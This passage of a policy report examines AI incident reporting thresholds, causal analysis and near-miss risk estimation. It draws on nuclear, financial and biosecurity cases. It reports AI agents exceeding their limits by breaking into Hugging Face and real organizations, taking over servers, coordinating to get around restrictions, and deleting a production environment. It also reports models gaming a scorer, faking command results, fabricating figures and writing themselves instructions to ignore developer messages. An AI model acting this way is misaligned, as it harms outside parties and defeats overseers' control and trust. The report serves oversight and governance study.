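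The hardest condition to satisfy is the last one, that the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that the intrusion did limited financial damage and injured nobody, so it fell far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the definition. But the clause is about what an event shows about risk, and an event can reveal a large risk while doing little damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with these laws, divides hacking ability into three tiers. Its examples for the top tier include finding and exploiting unknown flaws without help, organizing an attack campaign, and sustaining it without human intervention. The agents did something close to all of these in July. A lawyer could still argue that Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure like a power grid, and that the top tier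 requires a model to defeat many hardened critical systems.

There was a reasonable case for reporting the hack, but the state rejected it. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover all security incidents at AI companies. That principle is reasonable, but this hack differed from most such incidents because the intruders were the AI company's own models. Snow testified 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report, when the public knew much less about whether the agents had hidden anything.

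At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. OpenAI has since asked California to add to the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### Needing the answer before filing the report

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the definition is circular. Governments want incident reports to learn whether a model deceived its developer and whether the danger has grown, but under these laws somebody has to answer both questions before a report is due. In terms of the five steps of recognition, the developer must judge how close an event came to catastrophe before it can be classified as one that officials would examine.

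Members of the public can file reports too, although the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to review them. On 16 July Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose agents they were or whether they had deceived their developer. OpenAI had the transcripts but took more than a month to publish a full account of them.

A report has to give the reasons the incident qualifies, so a developer that files under the deception clause is stating in writing that its model has shown a materially increased risk of mass death or enormous damage. Most company lawyers would want to be very sure before signing that, even though the law allows amended reports, which would let a company in doubt file early and correct itself later.

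Even a completed report might have been of little use. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed what officials would need to know, including whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before and how it planned to restart its tests safely. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the answer to the first question, which turned out to be the most important fact about the affair, but "a short and plain statement" of the intrusion could have left it out.

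### Five days in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. These are events that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) find that all four categories require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights.

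The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to comply with the Act, goes somewhat further. OpenAI has signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives the two most relevant deadlines. After becoming aware of an incident, a provider has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and to national authorities.

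The Hugging Face intrusion fits the first of these much better than it fits anything in SB 53. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 25 July. According to KQED, the company told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. The Code does not require anyone to publish a report.

The shorter deadline could have mattered more if OpenAI had applied it to its own server. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. If that counted as a serious breach, a report was due by 10 July, the day before agents began running commands inside Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. One day's notice would probably not have let a regulator stop anything, but whoever wrote the report would have had to explain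 what the agents had been doing on the server, and that might have alerted the people who approved the restart to the message board.

What European regulators have done since is less clear. OpenAI said in September that it was working with dozens of government agencies worldwide, and The Next Web asked whether the AI Office was one of them. In July, Arnold and Llerena described enforcement of the Act as still to come.

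### How OpenAI classified the German wiki

A developer has to classify an event before any regulator sees it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. Under the safety plan, somebody first has to raise an event as a possible incident. Staff then decide whether it qualifies and how severe it is. OpenAI works out later whether any law requires it to tell the authorities, so it never considers that question for an event that nobody raised or that staff decided was not an incident.

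That may be what happened to the agents that filled DseWiki with messages. OpenAI treated that episode as misalignment but handled the Hugging Face episode as a traditional security incident. Security incidents have responders, victims to notify and sometimes a legal deadline. Misalignment examples had none of these at OpenAI, and researchers could write them up when they had something to say.

In both the intrusion and the wiki incident, agents that were supposed to work separately found a shared place to write and exchanged ways around their restrictions. The Next Web sees a real distinction between the two, because the intrusion had security consequences for another company while the wiki incident looked to OpenAI like a research finding. But the wiki also belonged to someone else, who spent hours cleaning it up. The main difference was how much harm followed, which is a poor basis for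 sorting events if the aim is to learn from near misses.

OpenAI's categories did not cover the wiki, and the regulators' categories would not have fixed that. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover it either, and The Next Web concludes that it does not fit cleanly into any of the Code's categories.

Once the story was public, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting misalignment. It published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with reports of six incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how it works. Any employee can flag a case, which the safety and alignment teams then review and place on one of three tracks:

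- "Ready for disclosure", with a public report within six business days
- "Minor investigation", with a public report within 12 business days
- "Larger investigation", generally for complex cases that involve third parties, with a longer process

These tracks depend on how much investigation a case needs, and they don't require that anyone was hurt. In one of the six reports, an unreleased model had to summarize its own work so that it could continue later. In 27 of these summaries, it inserted instructions to itself, such as to ignore messages from the developer. In another report, a model searched public code for exposed access keys, then made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. Neither case would likely qualify under the harm-based parts of SB 53, though the first is closer to what the law means by deception than much of what happened at Hugging Face.

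The framework is therefore much more open to near misses than the laws are. OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain, and that it wants to develop more objective criteria with other companies and regulators. For now, disclosure depends heavily on the judgment of its staff. An employee who thinks a case has been wrongly kept private can appeal to senior leadership, but not to anyone outside the company.

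Cases involving outsiders go on the slowest track. Some delay is reasonable, since publishing a security hole before the victim has fixed it helps other attackers. But the wiki case would probably have gone on that track, and the wiki's host said that OpenAI had not been in touch. People whose systems an agent has entered need to hear about it well before the public does.

The six reports also show that some incidents may be discovered late. OpenAI says it observed the behaviour in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October. If both are right, OpenAI noticed that incident at least four months after it happened.

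### Thresholds that would admit near misses

Wei and Heim divide the path to harm into four stages: hazard, situation, near miss and harm event. A hazard becomes a situation when the flawed system operates in an environment where the flaw matters. At OpenAI, the weakness in the package server was a hazard, and giving thousands of hacking agents access to the server created a situation. The run of 26 and 27 June, in which agents took control of the server and searched the network, was a near miss relative to a break-in at another company. The harm events came in July. SB 53 sets its reporting threshold at the harm event stage for three of its four categories, and near the most severe end of that stage for one of those three.

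Gomez and colleagues propose a framework that covers incidents at an earlier stage. To decide which incidents need an international response, it applies eight criteria in sequence and sorts incidents into "escalate", "alert" and "discard". Some events escalate whether or not anyone has been harmed: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, or a developer losing control of its model. This approach is based on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox, without waiting to see how many people catch it. Under the last criterion, which covers near misses, a closely averted incident results in an alert if it has revealed a failure that could affect other systems or countries.

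They tried the framework on ten incidents. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, an AI agent platform, in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million login tokens. The harm was modest, but a criminal could have done far more with the same access, so the near-miss criterion produced an alert. The framework excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. AI must be found to be a cause before an event can be assessed as a near miss. A little of the circularity that Arnold and Llerena object to therefore remains, since finding the cause may take the investigation that an alert would prompt.

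Another of the eight criteria, which would have been useful at OpenAI, counts incidents as one if they share a root cause within a set period, even if each is too small to matter alone. Gomez and colleagues borrow this from EU rules for banks and other financial firms. Under such a rule, the message board in May, the alert in June and the compromised server in July would have counted as a single incident, possibly along with the wiki. Those EU rules also have thresholds that firms can check quickly, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, a duration of more than 24 hours or losses of more than €100,000. SB 53 has no threshold between one injured person and a billion dollars in damage.

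Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on what is most likely to change people's understanding of the risks: unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in areas such as hacking, and failures of safety or security. They would still accept deception and loss of control as grounds for a report, but would no longer require them. Whether an event was "unexpected" is still a matter of opinion, and a company embarrassed by an event may decide that it had expected it. A threshold based on barriers would be easier to apply, such as an agent reaching any system that its developer had not authorized it to use. A developer can establish that from its logs without knowing what the agent intended or how bad the outcome could have been. The June run, the wiki and Anthropic's four break-ins would all have met this threshold.

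Clear wording matters because companies use gaps in the rules to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that require firms to report data breaches. Some states exempted encrypted data, and firms there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Gomez and colleagues find no binding AI rule anywhere that requires companies to report near misses. They argue that reporting should be mandatory because developers are usually the only ones who can see a danger before it does harm, and they have the least incentive to report it. Voluntary reporting can work, as it does in aviation, but Wei and Heim describe an American railway program modeled on aviation's that only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

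### What a lower threshold would cost

Requiring reports of near misses as well as harm will bring in more reports, but nobody knows how many more. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm. At that ratio, a law covering near misses would produce between five and six times as many reports as one limited to harm. Another estimate in their paper is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. An agency could handle the smaller increase with a few more staff, but the larger one could make the important reports hard to find.

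The volume of reports is less of a problem if each one is short. Arnold and Llerena suggest brief reports for a wide range of events and detailed disclosures for a narrower range. Companies could report most events periodically, in aggregate and without names, and send immediate notices only for the most severe. Anthropic's search of its transcripts flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Filing a separate form for each would be impractical, but a quarterly table showing how many agents got past each barrier would be short, and officials could compare it with the previous quarter's.

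A lower threshold may also discourage companies from looking, which is a more serious problem. Under SB 53, the 15 days begin when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never searches its transcripts has nothing to report. Anthropic found its break-ins because it chose to search. If the law had required a report for every break-in, and perhaps imposed a penalty, a more cautious company might have chosen not to search. Confidential reports and protection from punishment would reduce that temptation, as they did for pilots, but would not give companies a reason to start searching.

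Arnold and Llerena notice the same problem with risk assessments. If a company has a duty to report only when it carries out an assessment, it has a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly. They propose setting minimum requirements for the assessment itself. A similar rule for incidents would require developers to search for them and to report how many transcripts they had checked, how they had checked them, and what they had found. A regulator could then tell whether a company that reported no incidents had looked for any.

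## Establishing what caused an event

Suppose the driver who nearly hit the cyclist at the junction was delivering parcels. The triggering act was driving through a red light. The light should have been a barrier, but a tree hid it. The council had chosen not to put up a second signal on the far side of the road. The delivery company paid by the parcel, which gave drivers an incentive to hurry. An investigator could write an accurate report around any one of these four explanations.

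The usual test for a cause is whether the event would have happened without it. Several things can pass that test for the same event, so causes don't divide into shares that add up to a whole. If the close call needed both a hidden light and a hurried driver, removing either would have prevented it, and calling it "70% human error" would have no clear meaning.

Who learns from an event depends on which explanation people accept. Only one driver learns from a report about the driver, but a report about pay by the parcel could change how every delivery company in the country treats its staff.

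### Three disputed causes

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. That September two US financial regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced this "Flash Crash" to one large sell order. A mutual fund company had set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company set its program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders began passing the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Prices started to recover after an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds.

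In April 2015, American prosecutors added a second explanation when they charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in west London, with contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. The authorities calculated that his orders at times made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in that market on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. But he had cancelled the orders shortly before the steepest part of the fall, and had used the same method on many days without a crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin, who later analysed the exchange's data, concluded that the big sell order and an already unsettled market explained the crash better than Sarao's spoofing did.

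Fund managers needed better programs if the sell order was to blame, while the exchange needed to act faster against a trader it had been questioning since 2009 if the cause was spoofing. Regulators could take some steps without knowing which it was. In June 2010 the SEC approved automatic trading pauses for individual shares, which would help regardless of what had set off the fall.

The cause of the 1977 influenza outbreak is still unsettled. That year, a strain that had stopped circulating two decades earlier began infecting people in China and the Soviet Union and then spread around the world. It mostly affected people under about 25, because older people had been exposed to it before. In 1978, the virologist Peter Palese and colleagues found that it closely matched strains from 1950. Influenza changes constantly as it passes from person to person, so a strain that had barely changed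 in 27 years had probably been frozen for most of that time.

People could have let the virus out in at least two ways, through a laboratory escape or through a vaccine trial that used live virus. Chinese scientists reported at the time that the laboratories concerned had either never kept the virus or not worked with it for a long time. Palese later wrote that a leading Chinese virologist had blamed vaccine trials involving several thousand military recruits, but that is second-hand evidence. Critics of risky virus research often cite 1977 as a laboratory accident. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall, two biosecurity researchers, argued in 2015 that a vaccine trial was more likely. If so, the outbreak is a warning more to people who run vaccine trials than to people who modify viruses.

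At least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in spring 1979, and the authorities falsely blamed tainted meat. The explanation was believable because livestock in the region did catch anthrax. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who examined the Soviet account in the 1980s, found it plausible. In May 1992, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had been responsible.

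There was also physical evidence, independent of Yeltsin's word. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies, which the KGB did not find when it seized the hospital records. In 42 cases, the pattern of damage in the chest, around the lymph nodes that drain the lungs, pointed to inhaled spores. Meselson and colleagues interviewed survivors and relatives and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from a military microbiology facility. Animals had died in villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away. Tainted meat would not explain why the cases lay along this line, which matched the wind direction in weather records for 2 April, shortly before people began to fall ill.

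Even so, the map shows only where the spores came from. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started without it, but he had heard this from others. While people accepted the meat story, food inspectors had something to fix, and nobody outside the military had a reason to ask about filters.

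### "User error, not AI"

In mid-December 2025, a system used by customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, went down for 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to it, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a Financial Times report summarized by The Standard. The report relied on four people familiar with the matter. A senior AWS employee also told the Financial Times that there had been at least two such outages, according to The Decoder.

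Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the second outage had not happened. It said the fault had affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It argued any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo answered that a person could have made the same error, but that in this case an AI agent had made it.

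Amazon's argument shows that the access settings were a cause of the outage, but it doesn't rule out the agent's decision as another. If the newspaper's account is right, the outage required both an agent that chose to delete a working system and permissions that let it do so. Kiro therefore played an important part by the AI Incident Database's test, which is that the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI.

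Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which is a sensible repair to the barrier. But another company whose engineers use a coding agent would learn less from "user error" than from hearing that an agent had tried to solve a problem by deleting the environment and starting again. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the explanation that leaves Kiro out.

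Journalists can also blame AI for an event it didn't cause. The Financial Times suggested that AI-written code had caused several outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that AI had not caused it. Amazon also said that other outlets kept repeating the claims after the newspaper had corrected some of them.

In November 2026, many people blamed AI for a week of unrelated failures. Microsoft's email service went down, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours, and JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines also had outages. The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026) found no indication that AI was involved in any of them. Aviation officials blamed the replacement of old copper wiring. Associated Press' *Tech outages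 are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that Microsoft partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. Yet the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that officials thought the events were unrelated, then added that an unnamed technical expert believed AI was behind them.

AI may still be an indirect cause. AI tools have found so many software flaws that organizations are hurrying to install fixes, and a hurried fix can break something. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said this had put "enormous pressure" on companies and governments. If a rushed patch caused an outage, investigators looking for a rogue agent or an AI-assisted hacker would find nothing. AI would be part of the explanation, but the useful lesson would be to test patches more carefully.

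### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Accounts of what caused this catastrophe have changed several times since.

Suspicion first fell on AI. The US military was planning strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, which included Anthropic's Claude. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether AI was to blame, and that Claude did not directly create targets. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and others who blamed the people who had compiled the target list over many years. On this account, AI might have prevented the strike by comparing old and new satellite images or searching the internet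 for the school.

By contrast, an April entry in the OECD's automated incident monitor, *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), states that Maven "directly contributed" to a lethal strike. Associated Press (2026) noted that the Pentagon had still released no findings by July.

In September, American news outlets described the unreleased Pentagon review. Satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch at the site, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reports. An analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a system not linked to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence.

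So some of the staff were relying on Maven for a check that the manufacturer says was never its job to provide. That failure was due partly to the people and partly to the software. The headline "Humans, not AI" leaves out the misplaced reliance on Maven. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) leaves out the old intelligence and the cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths, although the summary beneath it mentions both.

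How much Maven mattered remains in dispute. Former officials told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that AI systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. A system that works as programmed can still contribute to a disaster if it produces targets faster than people can check them. To find out whether Maven contributed in this way, an investigator would need to know how long reviewers spent on the school and whether they would have spent longer without Maven. None of the published accounts includes this information.

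People also overlook AI when it is involved. A volunteer on a German wiki deleted messages from OpenAI's agents as spam, and a false tip from Claude to the Philadelphia police also ended up as spam. Hugging Face did recognize that AI agents had attacked it, but at first implied that a person had sent them. These mistakes are harder to count than false accusations because nobody publishes a correction to a story that never mentioned AI.

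### A wrong setting and a reckless model

In July 2026, Anthropic first described how Claude had broken into three real organizations during hacking exercises, and called the incidents closer to operational failures. Someone had left an internet connection open, and Claude had apparently believed that everything it reached was part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

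Claude could not have attacked anyone without the open connection, but the connection was not sufficient to cause an attack. Of the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, it broke into real organizations in only six. The open connection alone cannot explain why those six differed from the rest, most of which probably gave Claude less reason to use it.

Anthropic studied the model's part in the event by restarting Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package, from chosen points in the original transcript and changing what it saw. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, clearer signs of the real internet raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. When the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public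 internet, Mythos 5 never used its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the evidence one piece at a time judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified the systems as real after only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning because the model could recognize the evidence but interpreted it in ways that let it continue.

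These experiments point to another cause, which Anthropic had not stressed in its first account. None of the instructions specified which systems the models could attack. Without a reminder to touch only the named systems, Mythos 5 never stopped. When Anthropic inserted one, the model stopped at once in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% if it had taken three more turns since.

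| What went wrong | Evidence that it mattered | Who could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The exercise had an open internet connection | The model could not have reached its victims otherwise | Whoever builds and checks the exercises |
| The instructions set no limits on targets | A fresh reminder usually stopped the model | Whoever writes the instructions |
| The model explained away signs of real harm | Clearer signs changed what it said more than what it did | Researchers who train the model |
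| Earlier tests gave no warning | None had mixed real and simulated signals with an unsolvable task | Staff who test models before release |

If Anthropic had stopped investigating at the first row, it would have fixed its network and released the next model with the same tendencies. The biased reasoning in the third row still has no full explanation. Anthropic searched its training records and found no single root cause. The reruns are also limited, because they start from transcripts in which the model has already misbehaved and another Claude model simulates the replies from the outside world.

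### The terms of the outside investigation at OpenAI

Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were running an internal research model, which OpenAI had since deactivated, encrypted and closed even to its own researchers. Wijk and colleagues, the outside researchers whom OpenAI invited to study the attack, could therefore read what these agents had written but could not restart one and change the instructions, the test or the other agents' messages to see which of these affected its behavior.

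OpenAI set the period they would study as 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. That left out the training in May, when agents had begun using message boards, and the takeover of one of OpenAI's own research clusters between 13 and 19 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, about matters such as which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. The scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and OpenAI's own investigation.

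The limits on the investigation restricted which causes it could examine. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from strangers on a message board, but the investigators had no mandate to follow this up. They could examine whether the test itself had contributed, a question OpenAI had asked them to add, and they found that it largely had. An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the required way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. Impossible tasks are a real cause, but that finding is a lesson for test designers, whereas questions about training would have led to how OpenAI makes its models.

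OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. The investigators state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

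The records were also hard to analyze. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and at least 96 contained commands or results that agents had faked. Three people with six days on site could not read them all, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 worth of free access. A small share of the attacking agents had been running the same model. The investigators could not rule out that Sol had lied to them. Sol also missed a large amount of data for one chart and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear.

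Critics complained that the team was too small and its remit too narrow. Some said no other industry would call such an investigation independent, since OpenAI controlled access, could edit the result and could decline to invite anyone next time. They wanted something closer to the NTSB, which can demand evidence by law and publishes its own finding of probable cause. Others asked why the investigators had not used another company's model to read the transcripts.

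Wijk and colleagues concede that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data, and it replaced a selection of about 285 transcripts with a much fuller set. They say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI help.

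They also changed the accepted explanation of the attack. The agents already knew how to produce the answers to their test and were looking for a way past a scorer. Platformer acknowledges in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that it had repeated the earlier version, in which the agents broke in to steal the answers. A company that believed that version might have concluded that it only had to hide its answer keys better.

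The investigators' defence is a good reason for accepting OpenAI's terms, but it does less to justify OpenAI's decision to set them. METR has since agreed broader terms with Anthropic for Anthropic's four incidents. It will have at least eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the incident period, and permission to hear confidential information from staff.

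## Judging how close an event came to disaster

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, has calculated how likely near misses at nuclear plants were to end in damage to the reactor core. The NRC set up this Accident Sequence Precursor program shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). AI has nothing comparable, and people who agree on most of the facts about the Hugging Face intrusion disagree widely about how close it came to something much worse.

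### The chance that the remaining barriers would have failed

The analysts take whatever went wrong as given. If a storm has cut a plant's power lines, they set the probability of the storm to 1, however rare such storms are. They then estimate the probability that the remaining barriers would have failed too, which is called the conditional core damage probability.

Suppose, in a much simplified plant, that only two barriers remain after the storm. One is a diesel generator that fails to start one time in 100, and the other is a steam-driven pump that fails one time in 20. The possible outcomes form an event tree with three branches:

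| Generator | Pump | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Safe | 0.99 |
| Fails | Works | Safe | 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 |
| Fails | Fails | Core damage | 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 |

The storm's conditional core damage probability is one in 2,000. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event generally counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as an "important" precursor if it is at least one in 10,000. At one in 1,000 or higher, it is a "significant" precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress. The storm would be an important precursor but not a significant one.

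Multiplying the two failure rates is correct only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose each machine is as reliable as before when tested alone, but half of the generator's failures come from a flat battery that the pump also needs to start. When the generator has failed, the pump then fails slightly more than half the time. The probability of core damage rises to about 0.005, or one in 200, which makes the storm a significant precursor.

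Often nothing sets off an emergency, and staff find only that a piece of safety equipment was broken. Analysts then calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted, and look for other faults that overlapped with it. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives the example of a generator that fails its monthly test and may have been broken since the previous one. If the plant took its other generator out of service for five days that month, neither would have started during those five days, and staff would not have known it at the time.

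Plants have to report such events, and most turn out to be minor. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 165 reports for 2024. An initial screening removed 141, and nine of the other 24 proved to be precursors. A second analyst checks every case that remains after screening, and the plant gets 30 days to comment on any precursor before the NRC publishes the analysis.

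The calculated risk often doesn't match how alarming an event looked. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caught fire, the reactor shut down automatically, and the plant's fire brigade took 41 minutes to put the fire out. The conditional probability of core damage was only about six in a million. That was below the higher threshold the NRC uses for shutdowns at that plant, so the fire did not count as a precursor. By contrast, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that after the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, the NRC put the chance of core damage at 39% if another fire disabled as much equipment. Workers at Browns Ferry had saved the reactor with improvised repairs, using spare parts the warehouse was not required to stock.

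Hunter attributes about 65% of the total calculated risk from the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024 to two of them. Someone who only counted precursors would miss this concentration of risk, and users of the AI incident databases can currently only count events.

### The corroded reactor at Davis-Besse

In February 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found cracks in some of the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. One nozzle came loose while they were repairing it. Boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten a cavity in the lid around it. The steel there should have been 165 millimetres thick, according to NEI Magazine. Over about 16.5 square inches, only a thin stainless steel lining remained to hold back the reactor's coolant. The nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

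The plant's owner found two more faults that autumn. After a large leak, the plant's pumps were supposed to draw spilled water from a sump at the bottom of the building and send it back to the core. In September the owner concluded that debris and flaking coatings could clog the sump's screen. In October it found that debris in the water could also wreck the high-pressure pumps. The wrong coatings and the vulnerable pumps had been there since the plant was built, but no leak had ever tested them.

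NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) treats the three faults together, because they had existed at the same time for at least a year. On the most likely path to core damage, the lid gives way and causes a large leak (probability 0.03), the sump clogs (0.2), and the operators cannot keep the cooling going anyway (0.8):

0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048

With the less likely paths included, the corroded lid and the other faults raised the probability of core damage over the year by about 0.006, or one in 170. As of July 2024, no later event had qualified as a significant precursor.

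If the analysts had assessed the sump or the pumps alone, they would have found an added risk of only a few in a million, because large leaks are normally rare. The usual estimate is five per million years of operation. The corroded lid made a large leak about 6,000 times more likely, so the sump mattered much more. OpenAI's staff had a similar problem in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, when different people dealt with three signals one at a time.

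Davis-Besse also shows how easily people can overestimate how independent safeguards are. The plant had two emergency cooling systems that the NRC describes as "independent", but both had to draw water from the same sump, so one clogged screen could have disabled them both.

The figure of 0.006 is a very rough estimate. Nobody had data on how often reactor lids with holes in them burst, so the analysts asked experts how big the cavity might have been a year earlier and how fast it could have grown, then compared the possible cavities with the strength of the metal. For the sump, they took a middle value from a range of reasonable estimates. Different assumptions about the sump gave results ranging from several in 1,000 to nearly one in ten. Even the low end is above the threshold for a significant precursor, so the uncertainty did not affect the classification.

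With the sump clogged, operators might have tried to refill a water tank using a procedure written for a different kind of accident. The analysts gave no credit for this because nobody had trained for it or checked that it would work.

*Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a US Energy Department document, calls the discovery of corrosion on this scale "more of a first-of-a-kind occurrence". The NRC could still calculate the risk because a hole in the lid would have caused a loss of coolant, an accident that engineers had studied for decades. They had to add a new cause, but they already had models of what would happen next.

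### What the method needs and AI lacks

To calculate how close an event came to disaster, an analyst needs a defined end state, a list of the paths that lead to it, and a failure rate for each barrier along those paths. How much of this is missing for AI depends on which outcome the analyst is assessing.

| What the method needs | Core damage at a reactor | AI agents breaking into another company | AI takeover |
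|---|---|---|---|
| End state | Defined | Easy to define | No agreed definition |
| Paths | Modelled for each plant | Some known from real incidents | Proposed, but never observed from start to finish |
| Failure rates | Operating data, tests and expert judgment | Partly measurable | Almost none |

The middle column is more promising than it may seem. In the run of 26 and 27 June, OpenAI's agents gained control of a package server and set off an alert. If the disaster in question is a break-in at another company, the end state is clear, and one path to it became known in July. One of the remaining barriers was the on-call staff, who could have stopped the evaluation. Nuclear analysts routinely assign a failure rate to such human responses, such as the 0.8 for the operators at Davis-Besse. OpenAI could estimate its staff's failure rate by staging realistic alerts and counting how often they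 fail to halt the run.

In its reruns of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic came close to measuring how often one barrier fails, the reminder to attack only the named systems. In the NRC's terms, the barrier failed 10% of the time when the model had just read the reminder and 60% of the time three turns later. But these rates apply to one model in one situation, and Anthropic will soon replace the model, whereas a diesel generator stays in service for decades.

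Agents also differ from machinery, such as generators, because they look for weaknesses. A sandbox that contains one agent 999 times out of 1,000 might fail within a day against thousands of agents that share what they have tried. The NRC excludes security-related reports from its precursor program, so even the nuclear version of the method offers little help with an intelligent adversary.

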